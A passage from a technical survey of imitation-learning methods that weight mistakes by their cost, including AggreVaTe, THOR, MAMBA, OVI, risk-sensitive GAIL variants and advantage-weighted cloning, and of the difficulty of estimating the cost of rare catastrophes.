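E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k + V^E(s_{k+1})] − V^E(s₁)

where c₁ to c_k are the costs of the learner's next k decisions. With k = 1 this is AggreVaTe's advantage, and with k as long as the whole run it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

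In the example of the two roads, the window of k decisions has to be long enough to include the point where the learner falls. If the learner always falls at a bend 30 decisions after the fork, a window of 20 decisions won't change which road it chooses. But longer windows give noisier costs and make the learning problem harder.

The theory behind THOR addresses a different problem, where the estimate of future cost may be far from the best possible policy's future cost. A discount factor γ multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, so later costs count less. If the estimate is off by e, choosing actions as AggreVaTe does can add about eγ/(1 − γ) to the best policy's cost, whereas THOR adds at most on the order of eγ^k/(1 − γ^k). With γ = 0.99 and ignoring constants, the added cost is 99e for AggreVaTe, 9.5e for THOR with k = 10 and 1.5e for THOR with k = 50. But the theorem assumes that one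 of the learner's policies can minimise the k-step cost in every state at once, which rules out most weak learners.

In experiments on four simulated robots with continuous actions, THOR performed well only when k was about 20–30% of the run, and AggreVaTeD learned very little. In its original tests on similar tasks, AggreVaTeD had come close to its expert or beaten it. The results seem to differ because, in the later experiments, Sun and colleagues estimated the expert's future costs from recordings alone, and the expert never took over from the learner. The estimates were therefore poor in states the expert hadn't visited.

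### Imitating first

Cheng, Yan and colleagues proposed LOKI, an algorithm that starts with a limited number of imitation steps and then switches to reinforcement learning with the learner's own costs. Imitation improves the policy on average but not in every round, so LOKI picks the switching time at random, with later times more likely. In the first phase it copies the expert's actions, as DAgger does, and doesn't need the expert's cost-to-go. The researchers prove that the result is almost as good as starting reinforcement learning from the expert's policy, as long as the learner's policy class contains a policy close to the expert's.

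Imitation would teach a weaker learner to take the narrow road, and reinforcement learning would then show that this road has a cost of 208. But the learner also has to discover that the long road has a lower cost. If imitation leaves it with a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking the long road on each trip, it will fall off the narrow road about 2,000 times before it tries the long one, which may be acceptable in a simulator.

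On a simulated two-legged walker, imitation took about 15 rounds to match an expert that had needed 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, but it didn't outperform it. LOKI did, and finished about as good as a learner that had started with the expert's network. THOR and a simplified version of LOLS also beat the expert on two easy tasks, but on a hopping robot and two walkers they did worse than reinforcement learning with no expert. Cheng and colleagues blame the estimates of the expert's future cost, which explained more than 97% of the variance on the expert's data but were unreliable in the states the learner reached.

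D²LOLS, a 2023 version of LOLS for language models by Chang and colleagues, also replaces mixing with a switch. It runs AggreVaTeD for a set number of rounds and then changes to reinforcement learning, which avoids the theoretical problems of averaging two kinds of cost.

### Several experts

When several imperfect experts are available, each may be best in different states. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) gives an example in which two experts perform equally badly, but switching between them at the right moment is optimal. The paper's algorithm, MAMBA, estimates every expert's future cost and uses the lowest estimate in each state in place of V^E.

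This doesn't help a weak learner at the fork. A second expert who always takes the long road changes nothing, since the lower of 10 and 20 is still 10. Taking the minimum can only make the expected future cost more optimistic. MAMBA's λ setting does help, because it delays the expert's takeover, much as k does in THOR. MAMBA averages over windows of different lengths. With λ = 0, the window is one decision long, as in AggreVaTe. With λ = 0.9, the average window is ten decisions long, and with λ = 1, MAMBA becomes reinforcement learning.

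With λ = 0.9, MAMBA outperformed AggreVaTeD and a standard reinforcement learning method on four simulated control tasks. The experts were weak, with scores on one pole-balancing task ranging from 9 to 87. MAMBA did better even with a single expert, so much of its advantage seems to come from looking further ahead. Adding weaker experts often helped too, but the benefit was smaller on more complex robots because the learner had to estimate every expert's costs from the same number of runs.

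A successor, RPI, adds the learner to the set of experts. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) reports better results than earlier methods on eight simulated robot tasks. But RPI uses the learner's cost only in states where it is lower than every expert's. On the narrow road the learner's cost is higher, so RPI would still use the expert's cost of 10 as the baseline.

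The experts in the THOR, LOKI and MAMBA experiments were networks trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The results are good evidence that a learner can outperform an imperfect expert, but much weaker evidence about learners that can never match their expert.

### AI systems that imitate people

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raises a related objection to AI systems that predict what a person would do and then do it. Such systems seem safe because an exact match would never do anything the person wouldn't. No realistic system can match a person exactly, so its safety depends on how it falls short.

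In Christiano's example, a robot learns to stack blocks from a person who succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks over the pile. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also fail in almost exactly the way the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot therefore imitates the person best by failing every time, because its failures match 5% of the person's attempts and its slow successes match none.

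The cause is the same gap in ability, but Christiano objects to matching behaviour, not to using an expert's cost-to-go. Weighting by cost would solve this example, since working slowly costs little and knocking over the pile costs a lot. It wouldn't solve a version in which the robot has to choose its speed at the start. The person could finish a fast attempt safely, so the expert's cost-to-go would favour speed, just as it favours the narrow road.

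Christiano's fallback is to have the robot maximise a score for either the outcome or how well its actions achieve what the person intended. This resembles the remedies that count the learner's own costs. He considers this fallback sensible, but thinks it is still worth trying to fix direct imitation because maximisation may have its own problems.

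## Estimating future cost when catastrophes are rare

Every method that weights mistakes by their consequences needs an estimate of future cost. A few roll-outs are usually enough to estimate the cost of everyday mistakes, such as a wobble that takes a second to correct. But if an action leads to disaster once in thousands of runs, a few roll-outs will almost always miss the disaster, and the estimate of the action's extra cost will be near zero. Weighting could help most with these rare but disastrous mistakes.

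### Sources of the cost-to-go

Ross and Bagnell mention two ways to get the expert's cost-to-go. The expert can finish the run while someone adds up the cost, or the expert can supply an estimate directly. Simulators, planners, answer keys and critics can also provide it, and each has its own requirements:

| Source | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert roll-outs | An expert who can take over in any state, and a way to measure cost | Each run gives only one noisy estimate |
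| Simulator | Saved states, realistic failures and an expert that is a program | Errors in the simulator become errors in the cost |
| Planner that sees the true state | A model of how actions change the state | Ignores the difficulty of acting on less information |
| Answer key | Correct answers and a rule for scoring wrong ones | Seldom exists outside tasks such as labelling text |
| Critic trained on outcomes | Recorded runs with known costs | Unreliable for states and actions missing from the recordings |
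| Estimate by the expert or an engineer | Good judgement about consequences | Can be wrong by a large factor |

An answer key can give exact costs without any roll-outs. A planner is nearly as good when its model is accurate, because it can predict that a turn leads over a cliff without anyone taking that turn. A critic has to generalise from outcomes in its training data, so if it is trained on 1,000 trips without a crash, it has no basis for predicting a crash anywhere. The cost estimates in the LOKI experiments had a milder form of this problem.

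A more basic problem with roll-outs by a human expert is that, on a real cliff road, the trial actions that reveal the most about danger are the ones that might kill the driver. At 20 metres per second, a driver who needs a second and a half to grasp the situation has travelled 30 metres by then.

Even if the driver accepted the risk, the trial would measure how well a surprised person recovers from someone else's mistake, whereas Q^E assumes an expert who takes over with full skill. The engineer would also have to let some recoveries fail in order to estimate how often they do.

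### How many runs a rare disaster takes

Suppose that an action leads to disaster in one run out of 10,000, that a disaster costs 1,000,000, and that all other runs cost nothing. The expected cost is 100, but no single run ever costs 100. The standard deviation of the cost per run is

1,000,000 × √(0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 10,000

The standard error of an average over n runs is therefore about 10,000/√n. Reducing it to 10, a tenth of the true cost, takes (10,000/10)² = 1,000,000 runs, which would include about 100 disasters. The number of disasters determines the precision, so 100 disasters give an error of about 10% and 25 give about 20%.

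With only 100 runs, there is a 99% chance of seeing no disaster and estimating the cost at 0. If a disaster does occur, the estimate is at least 10,000, a hundred times the true expected cost of 100. The estimate is right on average, but it can still lead an engineer to choose the wrong action. Suppose a safe alternative always costs 20. The engineer would wrongly prefer the dangerous action 99% of the time after 100 runs of it, and 37% of the time even after 10,000.

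If the true rate of disaster is p, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So n disaster-free runs rule out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 10,000 such runs, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which gives an expected cost of 300 per run if a disaster costs 1,000,000. Showing with the same confidence that the expected cost is below 10 would take about 300,000 disaster-free runs.

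AggreVaTe's regression combines records from similar states, so it doesn't need this many runs from every state. This works well if the states also have similar risk. But if disasters happen only on tight bends in the rain, and the model can't distinguish those bends from the rest, it will spread the cost of the disasters over all bends.

The expert's cost-to-go has an advantage here over the learner's because the expert stays the same throughout training, so a roll-out from the first round is still valid in the hundredth. Measuring the learner's future cost corrects for its lack of skill, but the measurements become less relevant each time the learner changes.

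### Making failures more frequent in a simulator

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in a simulator and gives the runs that contain them less weight to compensate. Suppose every disaster in the example begins with a pedestrian stepping into the road, which happens in one run out of 1,000. The car then fails to stop one time in ten. The engineer can instead have a pedestrian step out in half the runs. This makes pedestrians 500 times as common, so the engineer divides the cost of each run with a pedestrian by 500.

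A disaster then counts as 2,000 instead of 1,000,000 and happens in 5% of runs, so the average is still 100. The standard deviation drops from 10,000 to about 436. Reaching a standard error of 10 now takes about 1,900 runs instead of a million.

The method depends on the engineer knowing what causes disasters and how common those causes are. If pedestrians step out three times as often as the engineer assumed, the true cost is three times the estimate. The method also doesn't help with causes the engineer hasn't thought of. If the brakes can fail on an empty road, that failure can now occur in only half of the runs, and each resulting disaster counts as about 2,000,000.

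Adversarial search can help find unknown causes of catastrophes. An optimisation program varies the conditions in the simulator, such as the position of a pedestrian or the wetness of the road, and looks for combinations that lead to a high cost. It may find a failure far sooner than random testing, but it doesn't show how often those conditions occur. If the engineer added the failures to the training data at full weight, the learner might drive very slowly down every street, even where a child is unlikely to run out. A search that finds no failures doesn't justify a bound like 3/n, because its runs aren't a random sample.

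The two methods work well together because search finds the conditions that lead to disaster and importance sampling estimates their cost. Both need a simulator that models failures accurately and an expert that can drive in it thousands of times, so in practice the expert has to be a program.

### Inferring costs from the expert's choices

Viano and colleagues' algorithm OVI infers costs from the actions the expert would choose in the states the learner reaches, rather than measuring them. It starts with a class 𝒬 of candidate cost functions and assumes one of them is the expert's true cost-to-go, Q^E.

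For any candidate Q, the learner's apparent extra cost at decision t is the average of Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_E) over the states it reaches, where a is the learner's action and a_E is the expert's. If Q is Q^E, these averages add up to the learner's true extra cost over all decisions, by the performance difference lemma. Q^E is in the class of candidates but is unknown, so at each decision OVI trains the learner against the candidate with the largest apparent extra cost. The true extra cost can't exceed the sum of these largest values.

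The algorithm learns a separate policy for each decision, in order. For decision t, it works like this:

1. Run the policies already learned for decisions 1 to t − 1, and ask the expert what to do in the state they reach. Repeat this many times.
2. Start with a policy that gives every action the same probability.
3. Find the candidate Q that makes this policy look most expensive compared with the expert's answers.
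4. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(−ηQ(s,a)) and rescale, as in exponentiated gradient.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the same states, and keep the average of the resulting policies.

The earlier decisions determine which states the learner reaches at decision t, so finishing them first keeps those states fixed while the policy for decision t changes.

Suppose one candidate assigns a cost of 20 to veering off at the cliff edge and another assigns 1,000, while both assign zero to staying on the road. A learner that veers 1% of the time looks worse than the expert by 0.2 under the first candidate and by 10 under the second, so OVI trains against the second. It can use this penalty without anyone driving off the cliff. However, the expert's choice to stay on the road doesn't show how much worse veering is. The size of the penalty comes from the candidates, so someone still has to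 make sure that the class includes a realistic one.

To come within a gap g of the expert's cost, OVI needs a number of expert answers of order

T⁵ Q_max⁴ log|A| log(|𝒬|/δ) / g⁴

ignoring some logarithmic factors. Here Q_max is the highest total cost of a run, |A| is the number of actions, |𝒬| is the number of candidates and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. A variant called OVI+ reduces the expert answers to order T³ Q_max² log(|𝒬|/δ) / g², but the number of learner runs it needs still grows with the fourth power of Q_max/g. With disasters that cost 1,000,000 and a target gap of 100, Q_max/g is 10,000. Its square is 100 million and its fourth power is 10¹⁶, before any of the other factors. The guarantee therefore offers no way around the problem of rare disasters, although real tasks may be much easier than the worst case.

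Viano and colleagues prove that recordings of the expert are not enough under the same assumption. They construct a family of tasks with two decisions and about X states, and a class of only two candidates that always includes the right one. Any method that learns only from recordings requires on the order of X/g recorded runs for at least one task in the family.

A cost function may rate two actions as equally good even though the expert always takes the same one. A learner that takes the other action ends up in a state that the recordings don't cover, and has to guess what to do there. In an even smaller example with three states, a broad group of methods that derive their policies from the candidates stays at least 0.25 behind the expert, even with unlimited recordings. Interaction solves this because the learner can query the expert about the unfamiliar state.

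Another result shows that a learner can know the immediate cost of every action in every state and still need on the order of X/g rounds of interaction in a task with two decisions. It has to learn which actions lead to high-cost states, just as a driver who knows that a ravine is dangerous may not know which turn leads there.

The experiments used four standard control tasks. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners' layers had between 2 and 64 units. Each interactive method got 10 rounds of expert answers, and each method that learned from recordings got 10 expert runs. The researchers repeated everything with 50 random seeds. Behaviour cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks with 64 units and got worse as the network shrank, but OVI performed well even with layers of only 2 units. These runs used a simplified version with one policy for all decisions,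 which the proof doesn't cover.

In a separate artificial task with a huge number of equally good policies, OVI approached the expert's performance much faster than DAgger, although its behaviour remained as different from the expert's as at the start. This is good evidence that a small learner can benefit from inferring costs. The experiments varied the size of the network but not the rarity of failures, so they don't show whether OVI can correctly estimate the cost of a rare disaster.

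### What an average hides

Even a perfect estimate of expected cost doesn't show how much the cost varies between runs. Suppose policy A costs 100 on every run, while policy B costs nothing in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and 1,000,000 in the other. Both have an expected cost of 100, so AggreVaTe would have no reason to prefer either. If the engineer sets the disaster's cost at 900,000 instead, B looks better, and at 1,100,000 A does, but no measurement can settle which number is right when the disaster is a death.

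*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) measures how bad the worst runs are. For a random cost Z and a level α between 0 and 1, it is the average cost of the worst 1 − α of runs:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }

The best ν is the cost that separates the worst runs from the rest, known as the value at risk. At α = 0.9, CVaR averages the worst 10% of runs. This average is 100 for A, but for B the worst 10% contain all of the disasters, so the average rises tenfold to 1,000. Choosing by CVaR still depends on the price of a disaster, but is less sensitive to errors in it. At this level, A has the lower CVaR as long as the price is above 100,000, so an engineer could underprice the disaster by a factor of almost ten and still choose A.

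*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) extends generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) with a penalty for the CVaR of the worst 10% of runs. GAIL trains one network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and trains the learner to make that harder. Santara and colleagues found that GAIL's learners had more very bad runs than their experts on several simulated robots. RAIL reduced this tail risk on all five tasks tested. On a simulated humanoid, the average score in the worst runs was 4,591 for the expert, 1,299 for GAIL and 4,640 for RAIL.

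Each of these figures comes from 50 runs, so the worst 10% are just five runs. A failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 runs would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing in the test. RAIL's penalty also depends on how unlike the expert the other network scores a run, rather than on how much harm the run does.

In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) also object that RAIL compares the learner's worst runs with the expert's average and ignores how much risk the expert takes. They add that the robot tasks had no randomness apart from the policies' own, and they did not find GAIL's tail performance as poor as Santara and colleagues had reported. Their alternative, RS-GAIL, minimises expected cost while keeping the learner's CVaR no higher than the expert's.

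They also prove that resembling the expert on average can leave a large difference in risk. In the worst case, the gap in CVaR for the worst 1% of runs is at least 100 times the distance between the two policies' overall behaviour. Their test on balancing a pole, with random variation in the force on the cart, shows the same effect on a smaller scale:

| Policy | Average score, all runs | Average score, worst 30% of runs |
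|---|---|---|
| Expert | 333 | 294 |
| GAIL | 296 | 109 |
| RAIL | 315 | 163 |
| RS-GAIL | 319 | 208 |

GAIL's average score is within 12% of the expert's, but in the worst runs it scores little more than a third as much. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 recordings of the expert. They note that methods that account for the tail need more data than ordinary imitation, because only runs in the tail provide information about it. About 30 of 100 recordings fall in the worst 30%, but even 10,000 recordings would include only about one run from the worst one in 10,000.

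Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, argue that an average and a single CVaR level still describe an expert's attitude to risk poorly, so they match the whole distribution of total scores. This requires a policy with some memory, because a driver who is already late may take a gamble they would refuse when on time. Lazzati and Metelli give a three-decision example in which no policy based on the current state alone can closely match the expert's distribution. Their algorithm RS-BC therefore records what the expert did in each state at each level of score so far.

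If the two distributions differ by e, measured as the average gap between the scores when both sets are sorted, then their average scores differ by at most e. For the average over the worst 1% of runs, the bound is 100e, and for the worst one in 10,000 it is 10,000e. So e can be very small even when the distributions differ greatly on rare disasters.

### Limits instead of prices

An engineer who can't assign a cost to a disaster could set a limit instead, such as one disaster in 100,000 runs. Policy B exceeds this limit, so the engineer would choose A. Unlike a cost, though, a limit doesn't reward a policy for being safer than required. A policy could cause as many disasters as the limit allows in order to save a few seconds per trip.

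Methods that set a limit on risk often enforce it during training with a penalty. RS-GAIL enforces its condition on CVaR by multiplying the excess risk by a weight and adding the result to the cost, and the experiments try several weights. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) also uses a penalty based on CVaR to keep a simulated drone out of unsafe regions. Its learner trains on the worst disturbances within a certain distance of the expert's path, which makes it more robust, but a penalty discourages violations without ruling them out.

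A limit doesn't remove the need for data either. Confirming a rate below one in 100,000 takes the same 300,000 clean runs as before. A learner that has to respect the limit *during* training also needs a safe place to start. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that the closest earlier methods for learning unknown safety limits assume that the learner has a policy already known to be safe, is reset periodically and can observe the safety costs.

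### Asking before acting

Plaut, Zhu and Russell propose that the learner ask for help before acting in an unfamiliar situation. This avoids the risk of starting with a dangerous trial action, as an AggreVaTe roll-out can. In their model, each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of surviving the whole task. It never observes the probabilities and learns only from the expert's answers.

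Asking the expert for help does not by itself prevent catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the expert would have avoided. For example, a learner might face a million decisions that fall into 10,000 kinds of situation, each with its own safe action. If it asks only 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds of situation. Each wrong guess might add only a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, but after about 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance of having avoided one is below 1 in 10,000.

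The positive result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the expert's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes aren't catastrophic. The second, called *local generalization*, is that an action the expert recommends in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Formally, taking the action the expert recommends for situation x′ when in situation x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

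The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in the class and updates the weights when it asks the expert. It asks at random from time to time, and also whenever no similar earlier question supports the action it intends to take. The updates keep mistakes infrequent, and the questions about unfamiliar situations keep the cost of each remaining mistake low. The learner can therefore control the cost of its mistakes without estimating it.

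As the number of decisions T grows, both the total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of decisions that need a question go to zero. The speed depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The extra risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra risk is about 1% with 100,000 questions in one dimension, and about 50% with 720,000 questions in ten dimensions. The guarantee is of little practical use for a car with a camera unless a few numbers can capture what matters for safety.

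*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to tasks where actions determine which states come next and the learner also has to perform well. Without help, such a learner faces the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell them apart. Earlier guarantees assumed that every error was recoverable, that the learner knew enough in advance to avoid disaster, or that the number of states was finite. With an expert to ask and the same kind of local generalization, the learner's average shortfall per decision and its rate of questions both go to zero, even with infinitely many states and no resets.

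In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies a learner that has no expert to consult and can either follow a baseline policy or do nothing. It can learn safely if situations come from a fixed distribution and not all of them are too unfamiliar. If they all are, it has no safe way to start exploring. The approach also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is reasonable for a program that recommends investments but not for a car in the fast lane.

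*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses an exaggerated cost to decide when an agent should hand over control. In terms of costs, each step really costs between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world allows for a far higher cost, say 1,001. Long experience of low costs makes the agent confident in familiar situations, but it can't rule out the huge cost in new ones. It gives control to a trusted expert whenever its predicted average cost reaches 2, which happens when it gives the huge cost a weight of between 0.1% and 0.2%. The expert only has to know a safe action, without having to recognise every dangerous one.

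Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does at least about as well as its best expert at almost all times. They also prove that if a sufficiently simple computer program can detect a certain kind of event, the agent won't cause one before an expert does. No computer could run this idealised agent exactly, so the result supports the principle rather than a usable system. Here the penalty for disaster serves only to make the agent cautious and isn't an estimate of anything.

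Asking for help and weighting by cost deal with different kinds of mistake. In the earlier fog example, a camera couldn't distinguish straight stretches from bends at the cliff edge. After a few trips the fog would look familiar, so a learner that asks only in unfamiliar situations would stop asking. But the expert's answer for a straight stretch is fatal on a bend that looks the same, so local generalization fails. To choose well, the learner needs some estimate of what each mistake would cost.

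## Weighting recorded demonstrations

AggreVaTe needs an expert who can take over in the middle of a run, but many engineers have only recordings. These often include mistakes and some information about their consequences, such as whether a robot finished its task. Behaviour cloning ignores that information and copies every recorded action with equal weight. A simple improvement is to keep the cloning loss but give more weight to actions that turned out well.

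### Exponential weights

Let π_D be the policy that produced the recording, which may be one careful driver or a mixture of good and bad ones. Its cost-to-go Q^D, value V^D and advantage A^D are defined as for the expert, except that the recorded driver continues after the action instead of the expert. A negative A^D means that the action has a lower cost-to-go than this driver's average in that state.

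A learner that simply picked the action with the lowest estimated cost could go badly wrong, because the estimates are unreliable for actions that rarely or never appear in the recording. *Advantage-weighted regression* therefore adds a penalty for departing from π_D. In each state s, it looks for the probabilities π(a|s) that minimise

Σ_a π(a|s) A^D(s,a) + β Σ_a π(a|s) log[π(a|s) / π_D(a|s)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. It is zero when they match and infinite if π takes an action that π_D never takes. The positive number β sets the size of the penalty.

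At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't lower the total. The derivative with respect to π(a|s) must therefore be the same for every action:

A^D(s,a) + β log[π(a|s) / π_D(a|s)] + β = constant

Solving for π gives

π*(a|s) = π_D(a|s) exp(−A^D(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A neural network can rarely match π* exactly, so training brings it close by minimising

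−E[exp(−A^D(s,a)/β) log π_θ(a|s)]

over the recorded states and actions. This is the log-likelihood loss of behaviour cloning with a weight on each example. The factor π_D drops out because the recording already contains each action about as often as π_D took it. Strictly, the weight should also include a division by Z(s), but implementations commonly leave that out.

The best-known methods of this kind differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. MARWIL and AWR (advantage-weighted regression) add up the rewards or costs that followed each recorded action and subtract a learned estimate of the state's value. AWAC and CRR (critic regularized regression) train a critic to predict the value of each action in each state, which lets them combine information from different runs. CRR can also replace the exponential weight with a filter that keeps only actions whose estimated advantage is favourable.

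### The cliff edge in a recording

On the road with 99 ordinary decisions and one at a cliff edge, an error costs 1 on the open road and 1,000 at the edge. If the recorded driver errs 1% of the time in both places, the driver's average extra cost per decision is 0.01 on the open road and 10 at the edge. With β = 10, the weights are:

| Recorded action | Advantage A^D | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, open road | −0.01 | 1.001 |
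| Wrong, open road | 0.99 | 0.906 |
| Correct, at the edge | −10 | 2.72 |
| Wrong, at the edge | 990 | about 10⁻⁴³ |

A learner that fitted this weighted data exactly would almost never go over the cliff, but would still make mistakes about 0.9% of the time on the open road. Its extra cost would be about 0.90 per trip, compared with 10.99 for the driver it learned from.

The weight of 2.72 also helps a learner that can't fit everything, because it makes the edge count for more than an ordinary stretch of road. But this benefit comes from leaving out Z(s). Dividing by Z(s) would reduce the weight of the correct action at the edge to only 1.01, and each state would count as much in total as it does in ordinary cloning. The derivation determines which actions to favour within a state, but not which states matter most.

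If the recorded driver never errs, every recorded action is exactly as good as the driver's average, so every advantage is 0 and every weight is 1, both at the cliff edge and on the open road. More generally, if the driver errs in a fraction e of decisions at the edge, the correct action there has a weight of exp(100e). That is 148 for a driver who errs 5% of the time, 2.72 at 1% and 1.11 at 0.1%. The weight is lower for a more careful driver even though the edge is equally dangerous. The recording must also include a fall for the weights to reflect the danger, and 100 trips by the driver who errs 1% of the time have a 37% chance of containing none.

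AggreVaTe tries the wrong action and measures the result, so it doesn't depend on the expert's mistakes. The fatal turn has an advantage of 1,000 even if the expert would never make it, and that advantage enters the loss whenever the learner's policy would choose the turn. Weighted cloning can't give a recorded mistake a weight below zero, so the most it can do with a fatal turn is remove it from the data.

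This matters in the earlier fog example, where 95 straight stretches and five bends at the cliff edge look the same to the learner. AggreVaTe's costs favour braking. Ordinary cloning from recordings of a driver who errs 1% of the time produces a learner that keeps up its speed with 94% probability. Weighting the recordings with β = 10 lowers that only to 87%, even if the critic's input shows which stretches are bends.

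The edge is critical because the costs of the available actions, including those the driver didn't take, range from 0 to 1,000 there, compared with 0 to 1 on the open road. The advantage of the recorded action alone isn't enough to determine this difference, so the information has to come from another source.

### How much data the weights leave

Lowering β makes the edge count for more, but it can also waste most of the recording. A standard measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*. For weights w₁ to w_N, it is

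(w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

It equals N when all the weights are the same and is close to 1 when a single example has nearly all the weight.

In a recording of 100 trips, or 10,000 decisions, with one fall and 99 errors on the open road, weighting with β = 10 reduces the effective sample size only slightly, to about 9,700. With β = 1, the correct actions at the edge have a weight of about 22,000 each. The effective sample size drops to about 100, and the edge outweighs all the open road by more than 200 to 1. A small network trained with these weights might handle the edge perfectly and drive badly everywhere else. With β = 1,000, the correct action at the edge has a weight of 1.01, and the method is close to ordinary cloning. When costs differ by a factor of a thousand, the useful range of β is narrow.

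Capping the weights limits how much any one segment of a recording can influence training. *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge whether each short segment of a robot's run moved the task forward, moved it backward or did neither. It adds up these judgements to estimate progress, then gives each segment a weight between 0 and 1. A segment with average progress gets 0.5, so no segment can count more than twice as much as an average one. On a towel-folding task with 972 recorded runs, success rose from 62.1% with ordinary cloning to 99.4%. An earlier weighting rule with the same progress estimates reached 92.3%, so most of the improvement did not depend on this formula. The cap is a drawback for dangerous tasks, because it prevents a catastrophic mistake from counting for much more than a minor one.

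### When critical states are few

Most moments in a task may not require precision. A robot can approach an object from many directions, but it has to close its gripper in the right place. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, studied whether a method that accounts for costs can take advantage of this. They compared cloning with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded actions and their outcomes without further interaction.

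Let Q*(s,a) be the cost-to-go when the best possible policy takes over after action a. Kumar and colleagues call a state *non-critical* if a large set of actions G(s) satisfies

Q*(s,a) − min Q*(s,a′) ≤ ε/T

where the minimum is over all actions a′ and ε is small. The actions outside G(s) are worse than the best one by about Δ(s). All other states are critical. The researchers then require critical states to be few: no policy may spend more than a fraction p_c of its time in them. Their result uses p_c = 1/T, which allows about one critical state per run. The road with one cliff edge in 100 decisions fits this description. A path that follows a cliff all the way does not, and Kumar and colleagues mention such tasks as an exception.

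Under this condition, they prove that a form of offline reinforcement learning can match or beat cloning, even on data from an expert. The gain comes from non-critical states, where a learner with access to the costs can quickly settle on any good action, while a cloned policy is trained to reproduce the expert's exact mixture of harmless choices. In critical states, the two methods perform equally well.

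The proof assumes that the recording contains every action in every state at least a minimum number of times. On the cliff road, the recording would have to include falls, so the theorem doesn't cover the driver who never errs. Kumar and colleagues also prove a limit for recordings that exactly match an optimal expert's behaviour. Without further assumptions about the task, no method that learns only from such recordings can improve on cloning's worst-case guarantee by more than logarithmic factors.

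Their experiments on simulated robot arms show how useful recorded failures can be. The offline method was CQL (conservative Q-learning), which deliberately makes pessimistic estimates for actions that the data don't support. The noisy recordings included failed attempts, and both kinds of recording had the same number of examples:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
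|---|---|---|---|
| Move an obstacle, open a drawer and grasp an object | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close one drawer, open another and grasp an object | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open a drawer and grasp an object | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

The advantage on expert data was less consistent elsewhere. CQL did worse than cloning at opening a door with a robot hand, 79.1% against 86.3%, and failed completely in a large maze where cloning succeeded 4.8% of the time. Without careful tuning, CQL beat cloning on only one of the three tasks in the table. The much larger gain from noisy data fits the cliff example, where a driver's mistakes show where the danger is. But noisy recordings also cover more situations, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that wider coverage from the effect of the information about costs.

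Kumar and colleagues also analysed cloning with exponential advantage weights. A single round of weighting can do little to promote a good action that the recorded driver rarely took. They proved that repeating the improvement several times can do much better when the recorded policy is poor and the data cover the best policy's states well. In small grid-worlds, one round beat ordinary cloning when the starting positions changed between training and testing, but did worse than full offline reinforcement learning.

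### Finding critical states with an adversary

If a recording contains no mistakes, an engineer can cause some. SCRIM (short for "State CRIticality Measure"), which Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, introduced, works like this:

1. Clone a policy from the demonstrations and freeze it.
2. Let the frozen policy control the robot while an adversary, a second network, adds a small disturbance to each action. The adversary learns to make the task fail, and a critic learns to predict failure from the state and the disturbed action.
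3. In each recorded state, compare the critic's prediction for the expert's action with its prediction for the same action plus the adversary's disturbance.
4. Turn the differences into weights, and train a new policy on the original demonstrations.

If Q̄(s,a) is the critic's estimate, which rises as failure becomes more likely, the criticality of a state is

C(s) = max over δ of Q̄(s, a_E + δ) − Q̄(s, a_E)

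where a_E is the expert's action and δ is any disturbance within a fixed limit. A state can have a high score even if the expert acts perfectly there in every demonstration.

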